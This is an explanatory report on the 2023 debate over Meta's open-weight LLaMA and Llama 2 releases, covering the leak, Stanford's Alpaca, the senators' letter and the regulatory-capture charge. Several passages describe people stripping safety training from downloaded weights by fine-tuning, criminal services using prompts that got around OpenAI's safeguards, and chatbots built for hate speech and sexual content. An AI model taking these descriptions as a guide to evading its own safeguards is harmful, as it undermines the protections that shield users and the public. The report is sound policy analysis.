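# Pressure from nonprofits, activists and senators against Meta's open-weight AI releases in 2023

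## Open weights, closed labs and the capture charge

In 2023 Meta released two large language models, LLaMA and Llama 2. It offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, but the model leaked within days. Meta then published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. Two US senators wrote to Meta to demand answers, several nonprofits argued against release, and a small group of protesters gathered outside a Meta office in San Francisco. They objected mainly on safety grounds, because a company cannot take back a model it has published and has little control over how people use it.

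Supporters of open release often reply that arguments against it serve OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies that sell access to their models while keeping the models private. It is easy to see how this applies when one of those companies makes the argument. The critics of 2023 were outside those companies, so their case can be used to test how well the reply applies to outsiders.

### Downloading a model and using one through an API

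A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The training software repeatedly compares the model's predictions of the next word in a text with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). Anyone with the weights, a fairly small amount of code and a strong enough computer can run their own copy of the model. An open-weight model is a model whose weights the public can download.

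The main alternative to releasing the weights is an API, an online connection through which users send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems whose every component is public. Most of the argument about Meta concerns one step on that scale, where the developer gives up exclusive control of the weights.

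Before it releases a model's weights, a company can control who uses the model and how. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, it admitted customers selectively and reviewed each application before launch, asking who the users would be, how open-ended the product was and how the applicant planned to handle misuse. It promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalisation. In a submission to a US government inquiry into open weights, OpenAI (2024) said that it had worked with Microsoft to find state-backed hackers using its models and disrupt their operations. It argued that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. OpenAI was describing the merits of its own business model, but a company can clearly cut off access to a model it hosts. It can also fix a flaw once for every user.

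Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of its control over the model. By default, it does not see what people do with their copies. It can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that websites that host models can take the files down, which stops many casual users. But a determined person can find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted.

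Outsiders gain much of what the developer loses. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of the benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own hardware and keep patients' records in the building. Programmers can adapt the model to a language that its makers neglected. Researchers can examine its inner workings and later repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas companies that sell API access regularly retire old ones. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abuse, needs a model without safety filters. People who download a model can also change what it may say, which the company alone decides when it offers access through an API.

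Open weights and API access differ less in practice than in theory. Large models need expensive hardware, so not everyone who can download one can run it. Many people run open-weight models on rented computers, and some of the firms that rent them out know which models are running and could help monitor for abuse. APIs are not perfectly secure either. Solaiman noted that attackers can exploit a system just by sending it queries.

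### Fine-tuning and safety training

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing. The second stage, fine-tuning, costs far less and trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. It can turn a general model into one that drafts contracts or summarises medical notes. Like the original training, fine-tuning makes small adjustments to the model's weights.

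Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A common method is to have people rate the model's answers and then train it to give answers like those they rated highly. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model scored about as well on multiple-choice exams before this stage as after it, so its ability came almost entirely from earlier training. This helps to explain why safety training is fragile. Exams are very different from dangerous requests, but the result fits the usual view that safety training changes what a model is disposed to do and leaves most of what it has learned in place.

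Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Some safeguards are in separate software that screens requests and answers, and a person who runs a private copy can leave that software out. Some closed labs (companies that mainly offer their leading models as an online service and keep the weights private) also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that this can weaken safety training too. But the company sets the terms of that service and can withdraw it.

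Both camps accept this account of the mechanism. OpenAI told the government inquiry that people who hold the weights can often remove safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues, who include a Meta researcher, agree in a paper broadly sympathetic to open models. The two camps disagree about how much harm follows. Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. In early 2024 they judged existing research too thin to determine this risk for most kinds of misuse. Bengio and colleagues accept the concept but add that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can together add a lot. As a partial remedy, they report that developers can filter dangerous material out of the text a model first learns from, which leaves less for a later user to bring back. In one line of research this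 resisted tampering ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

### Open weights and open source

Meta called Llama 2 "open source", and newspapers and politicians mostly repeated the term. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Its definition bars licences from discriminating between users or purposes, but Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice a few of its largest rivals, to get separate permission.

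Software also has source code, the human-readable text that a programmer edits, and a model has no exact counterpart. In October 2024 the Initiative settled on one in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which requires the weights, the code and information about the training data. Euronews (2024) reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 did not meet the definition because Meta did not disclose where its data came from. David Atkinson, a former lawyer for a nonprofit that publishes both its models and its training data, went further in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025). He sorts developers into "mostly open" and "mostly closed" and puts Meta in the second group.

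The term "open source" matters because open-source software has a reputation for spreading power around, and using the term for AI gives AI the same reputation. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, thinks this is unjustified. In *Open Source*, Whittaker (2026) grants that a downloadable model is useful for many purposes but argues that building and running AI still takes data, labour and computing infrastructure that a few companies control. If Whittaker is right, restricting open weights would protect those companies less than defenders of openness suppose, because open weights were not much of a threat to begin with.

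The accurate term for Llama is open-weight, but the label hardly matters to the safety argument. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it deters only people who are afraid of being sued. David Evan Harris, who once managed responsible AI research at Meta, told Nover in *Why Meta opened up*, "The threat of lawsuit is the enforcement."

### Where the companies stood in early 2023

The large companies had been sharing their models less openly for some time. Solaiman reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that openness was normal until 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months for fear of misuse. After that, developers were less likely to share their more powerful language models. Google and its sister company DeepMind most often kept theirs entirely in-house, while OpenAI typically sold restricted access. Meta was already something of an exception because it had made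 a large model, OPT-175B, available for download.

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research, with access granted case by case. Its stated reason was that researchers needed access to large models to study faults such as bias and false statements. By Nover's account, Meta also felt left behind by the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and wanted talent and attention. Yann LeCun, who led its AI research, proposed openness, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed despite a warning from Meta's lawyers that regulators might object. Meta made most of its money from advertising, so it gave up little by giving a model away.

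OpenAI was moving in the other direction. That same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay about machines that would surpass human intelligence. In a footnote, he wrote that the company had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness" and would now look for ways to share access to its systems safely. On 14 March OpenAI announced GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety.

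The other two closed labs launched products on the same day. Google offered selected developers an API to its PaLM models, with a waiting list to follow (Huffman and Woodward, *PaLM API & MakerSuite*, 2023). Anthropic offered its assistant, Claude, through a chat page and an API to customers who asked for access (*Introducing Claude*, 2023).

None of these positions was absolute. OpenAI had published the weights of smaller systems, including one that transcribes speech, and in August 2025 it released open-weight language models again. But in the spring of 2023, the public could use the best models only through the computers of companies that could refuse them access.

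### The capture charge and its three versions

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, describes a more ordinary route than bribery, in which lawmakers who know they do not understand a technology seek advice from people who do, and those people work for the dominant firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise stresses that the process "need not be a corrupt one". Scholars disagree about what it takes to prove capture in a given case.

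The capture charge is that safety arguments against publishing weights serve closed labs by suppressing their competitors. A free model that is nearly as good as a paid one hurts the paid model's seller, and a rule against free models would remove that competition.

OpenAI's own statements gave the accusation some support. In 2020, it listed revenue first and control of misuse third among its reasons for choosing an API over open release. In March 2023, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told an interviewer that publishing powerful AI was unwise, but conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy as competition. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, reported both remarks and the mockery that followed.

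People who make the capture charge do not all mean the same thing by it, and evidence that would refute one version may not affect another.

The strongest version of the capture charge is that closed labs started, paid for or steered the pressure on companies like Meta. If this is true of critics outside the labs, there should be evidence that a lab sent money, requests or drafts to a senator's office or a campaign group, and the critics should have treated the labs leniently.

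The network version of the capture charge holds that critics and closed labs drew on the same funders, hired from the same circle and absorbed the same ideas, so the critics came to favour what suited the labs without anyone asking them to. If that is right, there should be common donors, former colleagues and a shared vocabulary. The critics might also have quarrelled openly with the labs, which a hired advocate would have avoided.

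The effect version of the charge holds that the pressure would benefit closed labs whatever the critics intended. Their demands, had Meta or Congress met them, would have weakened the closed labs' competitors more than the closed labs. A critic who was poor, sincere and hostile to OpenAI could still have helped it, and economists call this kind of alliance between the principled and the self-interested "bootleggers and Baptists". This version doesn't imply that the critics had financial or personal ties to the closed labs.

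## The release and leak of LLaMA, February and March 2023

Meta's first release to draw outside critics, LLaMA, was fairly cautious. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and planned to check every researcher who asked for it, but about a week later anyone with a good internet connection and enough disk space could download it.

### What Meta offered, and to whom

LLaMA was a set of four models with 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion weights, which Meta labelled 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). They were small for what they could do. Much of the research at the time focused on getting the best model from a fixed training budget. Touvron and colleagues, who built LLaMA at Meta, pointed out that a developer trains a model once but may run it for years, so it can be better to choose a smaller model and train it on far more text than the usual formulas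 recommend. In their tests, the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. It also ran on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip used for most AI computing. The largest version roughly matched the best models that Google and DeepMind had described in print, though it scored a few points lower on a broad test of academic knowledge.

Beating GPT-3 did not put Meta in the lead, because GPT-3 dated from 2020. But LLaMA could compete with strong closed models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla. Meta and other groups had already published the weights of earlier models, but Touvron and colleagues judged that none of those models could compete at that level.

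Meta had not fine-tuned LLaMA for conversation, so the model continued whatever text a user typed instead of replying like a chatbot. Someone who wanted an explanation of relativity had to write the beginning of one and let the model finish it. Meta had also not given these models safety training, so people who wanted to misuse them had none to remove.

Meta wanted to share LLaMA widely among researchers, but not beyond them. It put the code for running the model on GitHub and withheld the weights. The GitHub page, Meta's *LLaMA*, directed applicants to a Google form. Meta emailed approved applicants a private link to paste into a short script that downloaded the files. Meta said that academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply, and that the licence was noncommercial to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". In his own announcement, quoted in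 BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023), Mark Zuckerberg emphasised openness, writing that Meta was "committed to this open model of research".

### The torrent, the mirror and the takedowns

The weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous and lightly moderated message board, at the start of March. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to Friday 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates it to Thursday evening, Indian time, and attributes it to a user named "llamanon", who shared the smallest and largest models in a thread about chatbots. The post contained a torrent, a file that lets people download data in pieces from one another's computers, with no central server for a company to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare the leaked files with the official ones, told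 The Verge that they matched.

CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody then submitted a request to add the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Any GitHub user can propose a change to a public project, and the owner decides whether to accept it. The request was a joke, since the page directed people to the application form.

The leaker had accidentally included their personal download link from Meta in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, saw that the torrent would take more than 16 hours to download and found the link while looking through the files that had already arrived. It still worked, and it was much faster than the torrent because the files came straight from Meta's servers. Presser shared the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within two hours, at about two in the morning Presser's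 time. Presser left a party to copy all four models to a commercial storage service that did not charge for downloads, which took 90 minutes. Presser's download script then worked again without using Meta's servers.

Presser concluded from the link that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and expected that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records. Meta would not discuss the source of the leak. Its statement, printed most fully in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said that "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness." *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices. Vice described the leak as the first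 of its kind from a major technology company, but nothing in the statement suggests that Meta was looking for another policy.

Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, after users put the model on both, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article written later that month. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about Presser's download tool. In it, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and argued that most or all of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed that copyright. By the next day GitHub had applied the notice to the project and all its copies, 403 in total.

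The takedowns covered many pages, but these mostly told people where to get the model. The torrent remained, along with every copy people had already saved. More than two weeks earlier, Presser had written "The torrent isn't going anywhere" in the notes to the tool, *llama-dl*.

### Why vetting could not hold

Meta checked who received the weights but could not control what happened to them afterward, because each approved applicant downloaded a complete copy. Any copy a researcher passed on would work as well as the original.

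A complete copy was also easy to move. Each weight takes up 2 bytes at the precision Meta used, so the largest model, with 65 billion weights, takes up about 130 GB. In the list of leaked files that shawwn (2023) published, that model is in eight parts of 16.3 GB each, which matches this estimate. All four models together came to 235 GB, and an ordinary external hard drive holds several times that.

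A second calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the risk of a leak depends on the number of recipients. Suppose a company gives its model to 1,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of sharing it, whether on purpose or because someone breaks into their computer. The chance that all of them keep it private is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A leak is therefore about 63% likely, even though any single recipient is almost certainly trustworthy. To reduce the risk to 5%, the company would need recipients who each had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking the model, and no application form can identify such people. The calculation assumes that recipients act independently, which is not quite true, since a well-publicised punishment might deter all of them at once. But each additional recipient still raises the risk, and Meta wanted many recipients because the purpose of the release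 was wide access.

Two US senators later complained that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", in the words of Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Stricter vetting or fewer recipients would have made a leak less likely and might have delayed it by some months. A company can also mark each copy to trace leaks, as film studios do with the advance copies they send to critics. The leaker's forgotten link accidentally served much the same purpose. Tracing can deter people from leaking, but it does not help the company recover the files.

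The result was arguably worse than either a closed model or an open one. Chris Meserole, who directed AI work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "still relatively closed to the public at large" but available to any malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* favours wide access but makes the same complaint. It says that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers, such as a team at Stanford University, would obey the licence.

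### Alpaca, and LLaMA on a laptop

On 13 March the Stanford team announced Alpaca, a model that followed instructions much as ChatGPT did (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). The team started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They gave some of these as examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 through its API and had it generate more, building a collection of 52,000 for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the collection, which took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five team members preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

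The test was small, the judges had built one of the two models being compared, and most tasks were short requests such as writing an email. Alpaca also got simple facts wrong, including the capital of Tanzania. Still, a university group had brought a free model close to a commercial one in at least some respects for under $600.

After considering the risks, Taori and colleagues published the data and the training recipe but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They banned commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms required it and partly because they had not built adequate safety measures. Their online demonstration used OpenAI's content filter and a hidden watermark in the text, but they soon closed it, citing its cost and the weakness of the filter. Despite these precautions, by 16 March the company Replicate had trained its own copy from the recipe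 and published instructions for doing the same on rented hardware, as Willison (2023) noted in *16th March 2023*.

The effect version of the capture charge depends on open weights being a real danger to the closed labs' business, and in March 2023 Alpaca provided some evidence that they were. OpenAI sold access to text-davinci-003, and its terms forbade customers to use the output to develop competing models. The Stanford team, which stressed that its work was for academic research only, showed that a customer with a copy of LLaMA could do this over a weekend. People worried about catastrophe also noticed Alpaca. A commenter on the forum LessWrong quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thought that people did not realise "what a big deal" the cheap retraining was.

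Hardware was the remaining obstacle, but it quickly became a smaller one. Just after the leak, Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint", since most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version. Early users also complained that LLaMA wrote badly. Presser traced much of this to poor default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and he published better settings.

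Programmers then made the models smaller by quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. At 8 bits per weight, the 65-billion-parameter version takes up half the space, and one user told Presser that it ran on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour. At 4 bits, the smallest version needs only about 3.4 GB. Simon Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* lists what programmers did with the models over a few days in mid-March. On 11 March someone ran the smallest version on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token. The next day someone released an installer, which they called "dead simple". On 13 March a Google phone produced a token every 26 seconds, and a day later an older phone produced one per second. Willison, a programmer, also ran the 13-billion-parameter version, which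 had beaten GPT-3, on a MacBook.

### Predictions of spam and phishing

After the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote on Twitter, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," in a post quoted by The Verge. He called the open release of such models "a terrible idea". Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Fraudsters writing to a million people had previously had to send them all roughly the same message, but a language model could write a different one for each, and nobody would be monitoring a private copy. CyberScoop likewise wrote that it was "eminently possible" to produce spam and disinformation with LLaMA as it stood, though it expected more specialised harms to take technical skill.

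Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was concerned less with any particular crime than with the fact that nobody fully knew what these models could do. In a newsletter on 6 March, Clark wrote that each additional public model was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability. Clark saw a "race to the bottom" in which companies moved from keeping models under control to spreading them as widely as possible, and attributed Meta's part in it to commercial strategy. Anthropic also had a commercial strategy and opened Claude to customers on 14 March, so the capture charge fits critics like Clark most easily.

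Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied to the predictions with an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023). They wrote that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been public for years and that they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. Since there were plenty of reports of students cheating and websites publishing careless machine-written articles, they thought it unlikely that malicious use was common but unreported. They also doubted that the cost of writing held criminals back. A spammer's hard task is to find the few people who will fall for a scam, and some research suggests that spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply. If so, a machine that writes persuasive messages cheaply would not help them with that task.

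Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they might be wrong and proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after LLaMA had circulated for a few months. They took no position on whether companies should publish weights. But they advised special caution about unsupported claims of misuse, because the companies that build closed models had an "obvious vested interest" in spreading them. This is a mild form of the capture charge, and it is fair because they treated the companies' interest as a reason to ask for evidence, not as an answer to the argument.

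Other defenders cited history or the danger of monopoly. Presser wrote that people had said similar things about GPT-2 in 2019, and four years later nobody cared about it. Presser's answer to those who asked whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements was "No, but we're not there yet." Di Ferrante thought open models were a net good because they kept OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only providers of advanced AI. Biderman was unhappy with the leak itself, and told The Verge that companies would find it harder to share anything if people ignored the conditions under which a company shared its work in good faith.

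### How people misused the model

The best evidence on crime comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which studied 212 malicious services and projects built on language models in 2023. Fourteen were services, such as FraudGPT and BadGPT, that criminals advertised in underground markets and forums. The other 198 were free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where users can set up their own chatbots. Most could write malicious code, and many wrote phishing emails or built fake websites.

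Malicious use spread quickly, with the number of services on offer growing from two to twelve during July and August. But LLaMA played little part in this. Only two of the 212 used a descendant of LLaMA, Pygmalion-13B, which its makers had fine-tuned partly on sexual material. OpenAI's models were misused most often. Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of the underground services. Six used OpenAI's models, either with prompts that got around the safeguards or by relying on older models that had few. The seventh used a modified Llama 2.

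The products were not very good either. Lin and colleagues showed people a mixture of real and fraudulent emails, and the participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails from these services, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated ChatGPT. The researchers also asked the services for programs to exploit two software flaws, and none of the programs worked. On this evidence, the wave that Ladish predicted did not come from LLaMA in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the leak would matter less than people feared, though criminals soon showed an interest in language models, despite the absence of documented cases in March.

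The study could easily have missed some misuse of LLaMA. A fraudster who runs a private copy has no need to advertise it. Nearly all of the 212 cases came from two websites where most of the available evidence concerned closed models. The researchers could not obtain five of the fourteen underground services, in some cases because the seller took their money and sent nothing. The low counts could mean that few criminals used LLaMA or that those who did were hard to detect. The study also gives an example of the control that Meta had given up. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the criminal services stopped working, even though OpenAI was not targeting them.

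The early predictions had mostly left out the clearest misuse of LLaMA. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, connected the 13-billion-parameter version to the chat service Discord, where users prompted it to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, so better protection against leaks would not have prevented this. In June, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* recorded allegations that people were using LLaMA to build chatbots for violent and illegal sexual fantasies, such as one named Allie.

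For *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed 18 developers and founders in this business. The creator of one uncensored chatbot called the leak "pivotal in getting it in the hands of tinkerers", and Allie's creator described LLaMA as a huge improvement on earlier open models. Some sites let users role-play sexual scenarios with child characters. Three academics told the reporters that such text would be hard to prosecute when no real person was involved, and experts disagreed about whether it made the abuse of real children more likely.

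Open weights made sexual chatbots easier to build. Developers had also built them on OpenAI's models, but they had to keep finding new ways around its rules, and OpenAI could ban them. Developers using LLaMA had neither problem. It is less clear how much of the harm came from the leak. Chub AI, the site with the most graphic scenarios that Weiss and Sternlicht found, launched its own chat service in July 2023 running on Llama 2, which Meta had released intentionally.

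## The senators' letter to Meta, June 2023

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Their positions gave the letter more weight than a complaint from a campaign group, although Meta had no legal duty to reply. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023) published the full text, which is five pages long and ends with nine questions.

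### The case against the release

The senators held Meta responsible for the leak because they thought the company should have foreseen it. They wrote that the full model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably". They were right that a leak was likely, given how many researchers Meta wanted to have a copy. They also hinted that Meta did not much mind, by putting the word "leak" in quotation marks and setting Meta's account of it beside a remark by its chief AI scientist that open models were key to the company's commercial success. This is harder to accept, because Meta would have had little reason to send takedown requests if it had been glad to see the model spread.

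The senators also wrote that Meta appeared not to have conducted "any meaningful risk assessment". They inferred this from LLaMA's research paper and its model card, a short public description of a model and its limits. Apart from technical measurements of bias, they found few details about testing or steps to prevent abuse. This slightly understated the testing, because Touvron and colleagues had also tested LLaMA for toxic language and false statements. But such tests show how a model responds to standard prompts, and reveal little about what a criminal could do with it. Meta may have assessed that risk privately. According to Nover, its lawyers had at least warned that regulators might object.

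The senators called the lack of information about LLaMA "particularly stark" compared with what OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and GPT-4. The comparison was fair on safety, because OpenAI had released a system card for GPT-4, a long account of the risks it had tested for and its attempts to reduce them. But Meta had disclosed much more about how its model worked, which OpenAI had kept secret for GPT-4.

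The senators also wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money to get out of trouble, but that LLaMA would write it, and would also give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They cited no source for this, but it is plausible, since Meta had not given LLaMA any safety training. They were comparing a finished consumer product with a raw research model, though in their defence, Meta had chosen to distribute the raw model. Safety training would have helped less than they implied, because anyone with the weights could have removed it cheaply.

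The senators' best argument was that OpenAI could respond to abuse by changing its model, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". They limited this claim to "this stage of technology's development". They acknowledged that people had abused ChatGPT too, for purposes including malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene content involving children. Later events supported their argument. For example, three criminal services stopped working when OpenAI retired old models.

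### What the senators conceded

The senators set out the case for openness before criticising Meta. They called open-source software and data "an extraordinary resource" for science, technical standards and transparency. They acknowledged that open access lets a larger community find and fix a model's vulnerabilities, and that having the full model allowed kinds of research and testing that were harder to do with GPT-4 or Google's chatbot, Bard.

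The senators also wrote that if a few companies held most of the expertise in AI, this could stifle competition and "further entrench incumbent tech firms". Open models could help prevent that. The capture charge, which would later cover both senators, rests on the same concern. A closed lab drafting the letter would have had little reason to include this concern.

The concessions only modestly affected the senators' questions. They asked how Meta had weighed the risk of a leak against the benefits to safety research, and when it thought full access to a model was necessary. None of the nine questions dealt with competition. The senators had described both safety and a market with many suppliers as good, but they did not say how much of one they would give up for the other when the two conflict. They did not demand that Meta stop releasing models. They wrote that the release raised "important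 and complicated questions" about when open release is appropriate, but did not answer them.

### The examples and their footnotes

The senators were less careful with their examples. They wrote that people had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, but their footnote cites a Vice article titled *People Trying to Use Facebook's Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*. The title mentions only attempts, and even a successful one would be a mild deception compared with the fraud and cybercrime that the letter was mostly about.

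The senators also wrote that Stanford took Alpaca down soon after its release because it gave incorrect information and "troubling responses". The headline of the Gizmodo article they cited gives two reasons, "hallucinations" (false statements) and rising costs, but the senators left out the costs. A chatbot's factual errors are also a different problem from criminals abusing it. The episode fits better with the senators' argument about control, because Stanford could switch off the online demonstration it ran but could not withdraw the training recipe.

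The worst mistake concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released openly in 2022. The senators wrote that people had used it to make pornographic deepfakes of real people, "which disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". They cited a Fast Company article for the number, but its title gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic, not the share that showed women. The article also dates from 2019, so its figure could not describe images made with Stable Diffusion. The mistake does not affect the senators' claim that Stable Diffusion made such images easy to produce, because they had a separate source for it.

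The senators were also only partly right that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in its "size and sophistication". Meta's earlier OPT-175B was less capable than LLaMA, but it was nearly three times as large as the largest LLaMA model.

The senators could have cited a better example, the allegations about sexual chatbots built on LLaMA, which the AI Incident Database recorded that same month. They noted that people had already used ChatGPT to make obscene content involving children, but they mentioned such material from LLaMA only as a future danger.

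### Nine questions and no public answer

The senators gave Meta nine days, until 15 June, to answer. In their longest question, they asked what Meta had done to assess the risk that LLaMA would reach people it had not approved. As part of that question, they requested the number of researchers who had received the weights, the criteria for choosing them, the safeguards against a leak and the names of the people Meta had consulted. The number of recipients would have been especially useful, because the risk of a leak depends heavily on it.

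The senators also asked what Meta had since done to limit the damage, whether it was tracking the use of LLaMA for fraud and spam on its own platforms, and whether it had changed its policies. They asked what steps it had taken in training to ensure that nobody could abuse the model after release, a guarantee that no developer of an open-weight model could give.

The senators also asked whether Meta had considered, for future releases, giving researchers access through an API or letting them run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's computers. They asked whether Meta had a rule for when a model was too capable or too large to publish, and whether it could share its assessments in a form like GPT-4's system card. OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, so following that suggestion would have moved Meta closer to OpenAI's way of working. But an API was also the obvious alternative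 for anyone who wanted to give access to researchers without giving it to criminals.

In their last two questions, which had little to do with the leak, the senators asked whether Meta had trained LLaMA on anything from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and when it used people's personal data for AI research.

Neither Meta nor the senators appear to have published a reply to the letter. Zuckerberg declined to discuss the letter with VentureBeat, a technology news site, but told a Meta staff meeting that week that the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach to AI research". A week after the letter, the business publication The Information reported that Meta was working to make the next version of LLaMA available for commercial use. VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described this as doubling down. There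 was no sign in June that the senators' questions had made Meta more cautious.

### Altman's call for licensing

The senators wrote three weeks after Sam Altman had testified to their subcommittee, and some people suspected a connection. The hearing on 16 May was the first in a series on AI. Altman appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's head of privacy and trust, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. Hendrix (2023) records in *Transcript* that Altman asked Congress to consider licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to develop or release certain AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were in charge, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, tests for dangerous abilities, and independent audits. Dick Durbin, who chaired the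 full committee, said he could not recall big companies pleading with senators to regulate them before.

Several facts make the suspicion reasonable. Senator Josh Hawley's office noted in its announcement that the letter followed the hearing with Altman. The senators measured good practice by OpenAI's products and documents. OpenAI also had plenty of private access to Congress. At the hearing, Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". By September, according to The New York Times' *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework* (2023), Altman had shown ChatGPT to more than 100 members of Congress and discussed regulation privately with many lawmakers.

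Altman's public testimony fits the suspicion less well. Nobody at the hearing mentioned LLaMA or its leak. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by small companies, researchers or open-source projects. He suggested requiring a licence only for models above a certain threshold. The simplest threshold would be the amount of computing used in training, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was for much more powerful systems in the future, not "for what these models are capable of today". LLaMA was weaker than OpenAI's own best model, so it would presumably not have needed a licence.

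Later in the hearing, Altman said that regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google". He added that open-source projects would still have to follow some rules, because even a smaller model could do great harm. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to lead the field, Altman said there were benefits as well as dangers, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. That remark gives some support to the charge of regulatory capture in effect, but it is very different from asking senators to act against Meta.

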